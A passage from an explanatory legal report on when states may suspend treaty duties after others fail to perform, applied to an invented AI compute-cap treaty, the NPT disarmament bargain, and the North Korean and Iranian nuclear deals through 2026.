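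Once the excluded states had access to the late model, on day 300, they could no longer use a countermeasure to obtain it. A state that took a later measure would have to be seeking compensation for the 120-day delay, and would need to show what loss the delay had caused.

### Impossibility, changed circumstances and necessity

These grounds depend on what has happened to the state itself, not on whether another party failed to perform. Under Article 61, a state may end a treaty for *impossibility* only if something indispensable to performing it has permanently disappeared. If the loss is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. The states that negotiated the Convention refused to extend this ground to serious financial difficulties. An excluded state can't use it to escape the cap, because refraining from training remains possible. A leading power might invoke it if a disaster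 destroyed the only data centres that could supply the hours, but not if chips had just become expensive.

*Fundamental change of circumstances*, under Article 62, requires an unforeseen change in circumstances that were an essential basis of the parties' consent. The change must also radically transform the duties still to be performed. In the Danube case, neither the end of communism nor the project's weaker economics was enough. A party can hardly call late delivery unforeseen when the treaty sets a delivery deadline, and the shortfall doesn't make the cap stricter. Faster progress in AI might make the cap harder to observe, but negotiators would find it hard to claim that they had not expected progress.

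*Necessity* excuses a state for breaking a duty if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea fails if the breach would seriously damage an essential interest of the states that benefit from the duty. An excluded state might claim that it needed a very large model to fight an epidemic, but it would have to explain why it couldn't use an existing model or obtain emergency computing time. Even if the plea succeeded, the state's duties would revive when the danger ended. The International Court of Justice has described a treaty in this situation as dormant.

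### When both sides have broken the treaty

If the excluded state trains above the cap without a valid ground, both sides will be in breach, but that alone may not end the treaty. Hungary argued that mutual breach had ended the dam treaty. The International Court of Justice disagreed, although it found that both governments had broken the treaty. They had already carried out much of it at great cost, and the Court thought that letting one of them end it because of mutual non-compliance would set a disturbing precedent.

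The same judgment held that Hungary could not rely on the other side's breach, the diversion, to end the treaty, because Hungary's own earlier wrong had led to it. The leading powers might face this objection if they withheld computing time and then cited the resulting training run as a reason to stop all deliveries. The causal link would be weaker, though, since an excluded state short of computing time can still respond in other ways.

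A treaty can stay in force even when a party doesn't perform it, as when Hungary never built its dam at Nagymaros. The invented treaty could likewise remain formally in force while the leading powers delivered too little and some excluded states ignored the cap.

### What an express clause adds

The table applies each route to the excluded state's training run after the third-year shortfall.

| Route | Main test | Procedure | Likely result |
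|---|---|---|---|
| Article 60, joint response | Material breach; every other party agrees | Unanimous decision and formal notice | Lawful, but agreement is unlikely |
| Article 60, specially affected party | Material breach that hits this state in particular | Written notice and at least three months' wait; settlement talks if anyone objects | Suspension only towards the leading powers, so the cap still binds |
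| Article 60, radical change | Material breach that changes every party's position | Same as above | Probably fails for late computing time |
| Exceptio | The two duties are an exchange | None agreed; its existence is disputed | Unsafe to rely on |
| Countermeasure | Earlier wrong; proportionate response aimed at the wrongdoer | Demand for performance and an offer to negotiate | Fails for the run; could justify withholding a fee |
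| Impossibility | Something indispensable has disappeared | Same notice procedure as Article 60 | Fails |
| Changed circumstances | Unforeseen change that transforms the remaining duties | Same notice procedure as Article 60 | Fails |
| Necessity | Only way to avert a grave and imminent peril | No fixed notice period | Fails except perhaps in an extreme emergency |

An express clause would let the parties replace most of these tests with their own. Any treaty provision that applies in the event of a breach takes precedence over Article 60, and Article 42 allows a treaty to be suspended under its own terms. A clause might suspend the cap whenever deliveries fell below 80 million hours in a year. The excluded state would then not need to prove that the delivery provision was essential or that the leading powers had caused the shortfall through a wrongful act. The clause could also shorten the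 wait before suspension and name someone to decide whether deliveries had fallen below the threshold.

The clause's greatest legal advantage is that all the parties would have agreed to the response in advance, so the other 39 excluded states couldn't claim that a run within its terms violated their rights. Most routes under general law fail when the duty in question is the cap, because general law has no substitute for that consent. Those 39 states would still face any danger from the model, so they might agree only to a clause that raised the cap slightly or suspended a different duty.

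## Does failure to disarm release non-nuclear states from the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has no clause that lets non-nuclear states suspend their restraint if the nuclear powers fail to disarm. Many non-nuclear states believe that the nuclear powers have failed, and some lawyers argue that this already allows those states to suspend the treaty, which would free them to build nuclear weapons. These lawyers are right that the nuclear powers have a legal duty on disarmament, but their argument fails because a new nuclear arsenal would threaten many states that had broken no promise.

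### The terms of the bargain

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All five had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, the cut-off date in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Under Article II, every other party promises not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.

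Article IV comes closest to a duty to support other parties. It preserves an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties undertake to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Parties that are able to must also help develop peaceful uses, especially in non-nuclear states. The article sets no quantity, price or date for this support.

Under Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

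The NPT makes some benefits conditional, but the conditions protect the nuclear powers and other suppliers. A state may use its Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy only in ways that keep its Article II promise not to acquire weapons, and Article III bars exports of nuclear material to non-nuclear states unless international safeguards cover it. No provision makes the Article II promise depend on whether other states fulfil Article IV or Article VI.

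### How the negotiators reached it

The treaty's ban on the spread of nuclear weapons is based on an Irish resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1961. Non-aligned states wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations too. In November 1965 they secured another General Assembly resolution, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), which called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It also described the future treaty as a step towards disarmament.

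The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, with no operative article on disarmament. Mexico proposed one that would oblige the nuclear powers to negotiate on a list of measures, including a test ban and the elimination of their arsenals. The superpowers accepted a duty to negotiate but refused the list. Sweden then got the words "at an early date" added to the article. India, which had pressed for firmer obligations on the nuclear powers, never signed the treaty.

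Two American lawyers draw opposite conclusions from this history. Daniel Joyner's book *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011) presents the NPT as a quid pro quo contract with three equal purposes: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. According to a critical review from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, he stresses that the early drafts dealt only with non-proliferation and that Articles IV and VI were added once non-nuclear states joined the talks.

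Christopher Ford, a former US envoy on non-proliferation, thinks the same record counts against Joyner. He points out in *Misinterpreting the NPT* (2011) that the drafters repeatedly rejected amendments that would have made the disarmament and peaceful-use articles as specific as the ban on acquiring weapons. Both are right about the facts, since the non-nuclear states insisted on something in return but settled for much vaguer promises than they had asked for.

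### What the 1995 extension did to their bargaining power

Article X required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The nuclear powers had only five votes, so they needed the support of many non-nuclear states. Indonesia and ten other states proposed rolling periods of 25 years, with a full review at the end of each.

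On 11 May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted principles calling for a test-ban treaty by 1996, early talks on banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals. The parties also adopted a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

The extension took away non-nuclear states' best collective threat. Under Indonesia's plan, they could have met again in 2020, compared the promises of 1995 with the results, and voted on whether to continue. Now the treaty stays in force unless states leave it one by one. Non-nuclear states can't restore the old arrangement by amendment, because every nuclear-weapon state can veto amendments. They can still refuse to endorse the outcome of a review conference, but the nuclear powers lose little when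 a conference ends without a document.

The threat to let the treaty lapse was probably weaker than it looked, though, because most non-nuclear states wanted the treaty to restrain their neighbours and would have harmed themselves by ending it. They also won further promises after 1995. In 2000 the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as one of 13 practical steps, and in 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan.

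The nuclear powers kept few of these promises in full. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the talks on nuclear material for weapons never began. The 13 steps included preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. A Middle East conference planned for 2012 did not take place. A renewal vote in 2020 would have given non-nuclear states a reason to demand an explanation for these failures, although the nuclear powers might still have done no more.

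### The argument for release

The case for release has five premises:

1. Article VI imposes a real legal duty.
2. The nuclear powers have broken it.
3. The breach is material.
4. Non-nuclear states accepted Article II in exchange for Article VI.
5. They may therefore suspend Article II.

### Is there a real duty to disarm?

The best authority for reading Article VI as a real duty is the International Court of Justice's (1996) advisory opinion on the use of nuclear weapons. All 14 judges agreed that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and bring them to a conclusion. In the Court's view, Article VI obliges states to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith.

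Ford had attacked this reading in an earlier article, *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), which calls the Court's comments legally ill founded. The parties promised to "pursue" negotiations, and no state can conclude a treaty by itself. The General Assembly had also asked the Court about the threat or use of nuclear weapons, not Article VI, and advisory opinions don't bind states. Ford says even Joyner concedes that the Court's interpretation was flawed.

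Defenders of the Court rely on the principle of good faith. A speech published by PNND, a network of parliamentarians who support disarmament, argues that this principle requires states to work sincerely towards the goals they have agreed on. Another commentary, *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, treats it as agreed between nuclear and non-nuclear states that Article VI is binding. The first premise therefore holds even on Ford's reading, but the duty may require only a genuine effort, which makes it harder to break.

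### Have the nuclear powers broken it?

Critics have plenty of evidence that is hard to reconcile with a promise to end the arms race at an early date. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. According to *A Broken Bargain* (2026), a commentary from the British security think tank BASIC, every nuclear-armed state is modernising its forces, and several, including China, are also expanding them.

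The nuclear powers can reply that Article VI has no timetable, as the Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* notes, and that the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 in January 2025, according to the research institute SIPRI's count, cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). A government willing to negotiate may also have no partner. Ford (2010), in *Ford Responds to David Lowry*, thought Britain met the requirement because its foreign secretary had called in 2007 for new negotiations on strategic arms.

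That is a very low standard. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice held that states with a duty to negotiate must do so meaningfully, and that a state fails to do this if it insists on its own position without considering any change to it. A nuclear power that rejected every serious proposal for years while enlarging its arsenal could fail this test. But a critic would have to prove the case against each power separately. Russia, for example, offered to keep to New START's main limits for one more year, and by August 2026 the United States had not reciprocated, according to BASIC. An excluded state in the invented AI treaty could prove its case much more easily, by comparing the hours delivered with the hours owed.

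In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, sued all nine nuclear-armed states over nuclear disarmament at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. India and Pakistan have not joined the NPT, so the claims against them relied on customary law.

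In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without examining whether anyone had failed to disarm. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because its earlier public statements had been too general to make each government aware of a specific accusation. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, which the President's casting vote decided, and nine to seven in the other two.

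Another state could avoid this problem by sending a detailed written complaint before suing. But since February 2017, the United Kingdom has accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disarmament cases only if the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent and take part. The Marshall Islands had asked the Court to order negotiations, not to release it from Article II.

### Would the breach be material?

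The nuclear powers have not repudiated the treaty, so the answer depends on whether Article VI is essential to its purpose. Ford says it isn't, because the ban on spreading weapons comes first in the treaty and is far more precise. Joyner argues that the treaty wouldn't exist without Articles IV and VI. Ford answers that negotiators often add empty language so that the losing side can retreat with dignity. Such language may be needed to reach a deal without being central to what the deal requires.

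This is a fair warning about negotiations in general, but it doesn't describe Article VI well. In the NPT's preamble, the parties declare their intention to end the arms race "at the earliest possible date", and disarmament remained central to their reviews of the treaty. Ford denies that the 13 steps of 2000 have legal force, since nothing indicates that the drafters meant them as a binding interpretation. This argument is persuasive for most of the steps, but the undertaking to eliminate arsenals is different because it describes disarmament as a commitment of all parties "under article VI". A tribunal could reasonably find Article VI essential, but it would still need convincing proof that a particular state had broken it.

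### Was restraint given in exchange for disarmament?

The promise of disarmament was a political reason for non-nuclear states to join the treaty, but that does not automatically make it a condition of their staying bound. The 1965 resolution called for a balance of obligations, and BASIC describes these states as having renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. The negotiators expressly made the right to peaceful nuclear energy subject to Articles I and II, but they wrote no similar condition making non-proliferation duties depend on disarmament.

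The treaty's duties are also more than an exchange between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Article VI binds all the parties, so non-nuclear states must pursue negotiations too. Article II protects non-nuclear states from one another at least as much as it protects the nuclear powers. Japan benefits if South Korea has no nuclear weapons, whether or not France disarms. If South Korea acquired them because France had kept its arsenal, Japan would lose the restraint it had been promised without having breached any duty to South Korea.

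### Could a non-nuclear state then suspend?

Even if a state proved everything so far, it would struggle to use a breach of Article VI to justify building a bomb. According to Ford, Joyner argues that non-nuclear states could suspend the treaty between themselves and the nuclear powers, which is all that the rule for specially affected parties allows. But a state that built a bomb would also break its promise to some 185 other non-nuclear parties, because it can't limit possession to its relations with the nuclear powers.

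The wider rule, which covers breaches that radically change every party's position, also fits poorly. The arsenals already existed when non-nuclear states joined, so a failure to remove them leaves those states in roughly the same position. A sudden nuclear build-up might change their position radically, but the law would then protect the states endangered by the build-up, and most of them would be worse off if more countries armed in response.

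The nuclear powers could add that the other parties accepted the remaining arsenals when they made the treaty permanent in 1995. This objection is weaker, because non-nuclear states had complained about slow disarmament for years and attached new disarmament commitments to the extension.

Non-nuclear states have milder responses. Kazakhstan or Australia, both large uranium exporters, could stop selling to a nuclear power that refused to negotiate disarmament. On Ford's reading of Article IV, suppliers may decide what to share, so neither country would have to prove a breach first. Their sales contracts might still prevent them from stopping.

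A government determined to acquire nuclear weapons would more likely withdraw under Article X than claim that the failure to disarm had released it from the treaty. Article X lets each state judge for itself whether extraordinary events justify leaving. Decades of slow disarmament hardly count as such an event, but the end of New START or a return to nuclear testing might. The state would have to explain its reasons to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty has a permanent seat and a veto.

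### How discontented states have responded

Non-nuclear states have mostly protested within the treaty. Disputes over disarmament prevented three of the first six review conferences from agreeing on a final declaration. The more recent failures are weaker evidence of this protest. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

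After years of frustration over disarmament, 122 states voted in July 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It bans possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and forbids parties to host another country's. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the treaty to the 1996 opinion and the duty in Article VI. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has joined.

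States that felt cheated over Article VI therefore accepted more restraint than Article II requires. They hoped to stigmatise nuclear weapons and put pressure on the governments that keep them. This also made it legally harder for them to regain the freedom to build a bomb, because the 2017 treaty would still forbid it even if they were somehow released from Article II of the NPT. Withdrawing from the 2017 treaty takes 12 months' notice.

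The choice fits how these states see their interests. Most have no weapons programme to resume, and they would be less safe if others started one. Their behaviour is weaker evidence of what countries with the technology and a dangerous neighbour would do, because those countries might gain much more from being free to arm.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on an outcome for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on naming Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam,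 never put the text to a decision, so no state formally blocked it.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. During the conference, successive drafts dropped references to the urgency of disarmament, to no first use of nuclear weapons and to a successor to New START, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The final draft also omitted the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely.

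The United States said it had been ready to accept that version. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an eyewitness account of the last day, reports that many non-nuclear states suspected the nuclear powers had lobbied for the cuts. By then, many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the conference adopted the text. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) notes that the text would still have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Because the conference did not adopt it, non-nuclear states also missed out on a new endorsement of promises they often cite.

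Iran made the harshest legal accusation in the UN summary of the closing session. Its representative called the refusal of the United States, the United Kingdom, France and their allies to eliminate nuclear arsenals "a manifest violation of their obligations". The summary does not record him claiming that this released Iran from Article II.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, drew the clearest link between compliance and disarmament. She told reporters afterwards that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that other states would uphold their non-proliferation obligations if the powers did not carry out their own duties under Article VI. But she stressed that the treaty's legal obligations remained, so her remark is best understood as a political warning. BASIC likewise argues in its commentary that the loss of reciprocity weakens the treaty's legitimacy but not its legal force.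 The parties will next review the treaty in 2031, and because of the 1995 extension, it will continue whether or not they agree.

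## What happened in Iran and North Korea when promised benefits were late or withdrawn?

Most non-nuclear states have kept their restraint while complaining about slow disarmament. North Korea and Iran dropped limits on their nuclear programmes after promised benefits came late or stopped. Both had accepted those limits in separate deals that required more than the NPT and offered energy or trade in return.

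These deals are limited evidence of how a suspension clause would work in a treaty. There are only two, both were between adversaries who expected each other to cheat, and neither was an ordinary ratified treaty. The United States treated its 1994 deal with North Korea, the Agreed Framework, as a political commitment and never sent it to the Senate for approval. Nobody signed the 2015 Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and the text in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* describes each side's steps as "voluntary measures". So the Vienna Convention's rules on breach did not apply directly to either deal. But both countries had binding duties under the NPT, and a Security Council resolution gave legal force to part of the Iran deal.

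### North Korea's freeze, 1994–2002

In March 1993, during a dispute with IAEA inspectors over how much plutonium it had made, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 21 October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework.

North Korea promised to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and the plant at Yongbyon that separated plutonium from their used fuel. In exchange, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material. They would have a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, with a target date of 2003. Until the first one was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year.

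The *Agreed Framework*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, set out the two sides' duties in stages. North Korea had to begin the freeze once it received American assurances about the reactors and the interim energy, so the freeze did not depend on actual deliveries. North Korea had to accept full inspections only when a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and to finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were finished. Late reactors therefore postponed these later duties but did not release North Korea from the freeze.

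The reactors were very late. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium called KEDO in 1995 to build them and deliver the oil. KEDO broke ground in August 1997 but didn't pour the first concrete for the reactor buildings until August 2002. Three months later, the Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises the US Congress, reported that most estimates put completion well beyond 2010.

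Both sides contributed to the delays. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, some shipments arrived late, and Washington eased few of its sanctions before 2000. The consortium's members argued about how to share a bill of around $4.6 billion. North Korea at first refused to accept a South Korean reactor design. In 1996 a submarine carrying North Korean agents ran aground in South Korea. In 1998 North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, and Japan held back its funding for a time. That year North Korea also threatened to unseal its reactor because oil shipments were late, but it kept the freeze in place.

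### The collapse and the withdrawal from the NPT

In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other main route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted to it, but North Korea later denied this. The freeze covered only the plutonium facilities. But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, North Korea had also promised to consistently take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea. That declaration forbids enrichment plants.

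In November 2002 KEDO decided to stop the oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor, and by the end of the month it had removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. By November 2003 it claimed to have reprocessed 8,000 fuel rods, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), although American intelligence agencies weren't certain that it had. The rods contained enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, a few months after KEDO abandoned the promised reactors.

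In January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its three-month notice in 1993. This argument is doubtful because Article X of the treaty does not provide for pausing a notice, and a new one would have run until April. North Korea cited American threats and IAEA pressure more than the late reactors to justify leaving. The other NPT parties never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and at their later meetings the chair kept North Korea's nameplate out of sight to avoid a decision. The Security Council took no action in early 2003, but after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test it demanded that the country retract its withdrawal.

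North Korea argued that the United States had defaulted first. The promised reactors were years behind schedule, and in 2002 President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil", although the framework promised assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. North Korea also claimed that it needed its old reactor to replace the electricity lost when the oil deliveries stopped. That claim is hard to believe, since the old reactor could produce only about 5 megawatts, or 0.25 per cent of what the two promised reactors would have supplied.

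In the American account, North Korea had been cheating for years. The online encyclopedia entry *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department from 1995 to 2000, as saying that the US government had known about the enrichment since 1998. If he is right, North Korea began its secret work at least four years before KEDO stopped the oil and at least five years before the reactors were due. Deliveries were already slow by then, so North Korea may have wanted insurance against an American default. But secret enrichment could not pressure the United States to speed up deliveries. The loss of the oil explains the timing of the reactor restart, but not the earlier enrichment.

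North Korea ended the freeze, the inspections and its NPT membership within two months of losing the oil, rather than responding in steps. The response brought back some benefits, but only after its 2006 nuclear test. In February 2007 five governments, including the United States, offered it the equivalent of a million tonnes of fuel oil to shut down and disable its plutonium facilities. It shut the reactor that July and received roughly three-quarters of the promised aid before the talks collapsed. It never got the light-water reactors, and it kept the plutonium it had already separated.

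### Iran's stated right to stop

Iran reached its deal in July 2015 with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power-station fuel, while weapons need about 90 per cent. It also agreed to keep no more than about 203 kilograms of enriched uranium and to use about 5,000 old-model centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In January 2016 the other participants lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

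In paragraph 26 the United States undertook not to reimpose the sanctions it was lifting, and Iran said it would treat reimposition as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Under paragraph 36, any participant could complain to a Joint Commission of all the participants, then to foreign ministers or an advisory board, in a process lasting 35 days unless the participants extended it. If it was still dissatisfied and considered the problem "significant non-performance", it could stop performing, notify the Security Council, or do both, without needing a ruling in its favour.

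The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a Washington think tank, considered the built-in deadlines a strength because nobody could prolong a dispute indefinitely. It also warned that if the process failed, the dispute might escalate and, at worst, end the deal.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions by November, although the IAEA had verified that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Iran kept to the limits for another year. The European governments had lifted their own sanctions, but many companies left Iran because they feared American penalties. In a May 2019 statement from Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the three European governments in the deal said they regretted the American sanctions and promised to put INSTEX, a special trading company, into operation. INSTEX completed one known transaction,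 for medical goods, in 2020.

Iran reduced its compliance in five steps, beginning on the first anniversary of the American withdrawal, days after Washington ended the last sanctions exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil.

| Date | Iran's step | What the deal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stopped observing the stockpile limits; exceeded the uranium limit by July | About 203 kg of enriched uranium and 130 tonnes of heavy water |
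| July 2019 | Enriched to about 4.5 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| September 2019 | Dropped limits on centrifuge research | Limited work on advanced models |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | No enrichment there for 15 years |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges | About 5,000 enriching uranium |

The fifth step removed the last operational restriction in the deal, according to World Nuclear News' *European leaders trigger dispute mechanism of Iran nuclear deal*. By February 2020 Iran had about 1,021 kilograms of enriched uranium, five times the limit, but it still enriched only to 4.5 per cent and admitted inspectors.

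Iran announced the steps publicly, about two months apart, and promised to reverse them if it received the deal's economic benefits. It could have reversed most of them by dismantling centrifuges and shipping uranium abroad, as it did in December 2015 when it sent some 11 tonnes to Russia. The E3 nevertheless warned of "increasingly severe and non-reversible proliferation implications", according to The Iran Primer's *Europeans trigger nuclear deal dispute mechanism*. They were right about the research, because engineers who have learned to run advanced centrifuges keep that knowledge after the machines are gone.

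### Was Iran entitled to do this?

Iran cited both paragraphs. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, claimed that Iran had triggered and exhausted the paragraph 36 process after the American withdrawal. In a January 2020 statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office, the E3 replied that Iran had never triggered the process and had "no legal grounds" to stop implementing the deal. Iran had written letters of complaint in 2018 and obtained meetings of the Joint Commission, so the disagreement was partly about whether these steps counted as a formal use of paragraph 36.

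Iran's argument from paragraph 26 is stronger. That paragraph covers exactly what the United States did, and it doesn't require Iran to use the dispute process first. The E3 could answer that the paragraph records only Iran's statement, not their agreement, but they accepted the text knowing what Iran intended. The words "in part" also fit a stepwise response. The paragraph applied only to commitments under the deal, so it could not excuse Iran from its separate duty to admit inspectors under the NPT.

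On 14 January 2020 the E3 started the dispute process themselves. Russia saw no reason for this and warned of a new escalation, according to Iran Watch's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2020). Ten days later Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, extended the timetable, writing in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* (2020) that all participants agreed they needed more time. The process produced no settlement, and the deadlines that Carnegie had praised lost their force.

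### Did the pressure work, and was the missing benefit the real reason?

Iran's five steps did not restore the benefits. In 2019 France proposed a credit line of about $15 billion if Iran returned to the limits, but the plan needed American consent and never received it. Iran was mainly pressuring European governments, which could not overrule American sanctions. Only the United States could lift them, and it had already left the deal and added more. The Biden administration opened indirect talks in April 2021, and by 2022 the two sides were close to an agreement. However, Biden had promised during his campaign to rejoin the deal if Iran complied, so he might have negotiated even without Iran's escalation.

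The loss of sanctions relief best explains Iran's conduct until January 2020. Iran complied while it received the relief and for a year afterwards, and its steps away from the deal's limits were public and initially small. The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which gives critics reason to doubt that it wanted only trade, but that history does not explain why Iran waited until May 2019 to announce that it would stop observing some of the limits.

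The later escalation had several causes. In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent and an end to extra inspections unless sanctions were eased. Iran began enriching to that level on 4 January 2021. The UK government's *E3 foreign ministers' statement on JCPoA* (2021) said this had "no credible civil justification". Iran went to 60 per cent in April, just after sabotage at its Natanz plant. Sanctions were still part of Iran's case, but by then it was also responding to attacks and strengthening its bargaining position. Some of its leaders may also have wanted the option of a bomb.

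### The return of UN sanctions

The deal gave Iran's opponents a stronger remedy, called snapback. If a participant notified the Security Council of significant non-performance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a dissatisfied Britain or France could ensure that the sanctions returned. Iran could stop its own performance but had no comparable way to end American sanctions.

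The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but the E3 objected that it had stopped being a participant when it withdrew, according to the UK government's *E3 foreign ministers' statement on the JCPoA* (2020). The E3 used snapback themselves in 2025. By then Iran had 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, which the UK government's *Iran nuclear E3 letter 8 August 2025* (2025) put at more than 40 times the limit. Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, and Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

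The E3 offered to delay snapback if Iran resumed negotiations, met its IAEA obligations and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *UN / IRAN E3 SNAPBACK MECHANISM* (2025). They judged that Iran had not met these conditions and gave notice on 28 August. The Security Council rejected a resolution to continue sanctions relief, and sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the resolution containing the mechanism was due to expire.

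The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the notice unlawful because, in its view, the E3 had violated the deal's dispute process. Each side had now accused the other of skipping the same procedure. Iran also argued that the E3 had no standing to use snapback because they had failed to meet their own obligations, as Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* reports. Russia and China agreed. In October 2023 the European governments did keep sanctions that the deal required them to lift, citing Iran's violations, but unlike the United States in 2020, they had never left the deal. Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the matter in March 2026 but lost the procedural vote 11 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

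Restoring the sanctions did not make Iran resume its restraint either. In early September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume some inspections. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Iran stopped implementing that agreement after the sanctions returned but still let inspectors into some undamaged sites.

### Iran in late 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026 without reaching a deal, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran again two days later. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the war has not formally ended. In November the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The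 IAEA's director general has estimated that the highly enriched uranium would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its inspection duties. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision. Eight days after the vote, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the restored sanctions, The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports. The sanctions remain in force for the governments that recognise them.

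Iran no longer gives missing trade as its main reason for refusing verification, which it now says it will accept only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. In February it told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports that Iran's ambassador told the IAEA board in November that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its materials and sites.

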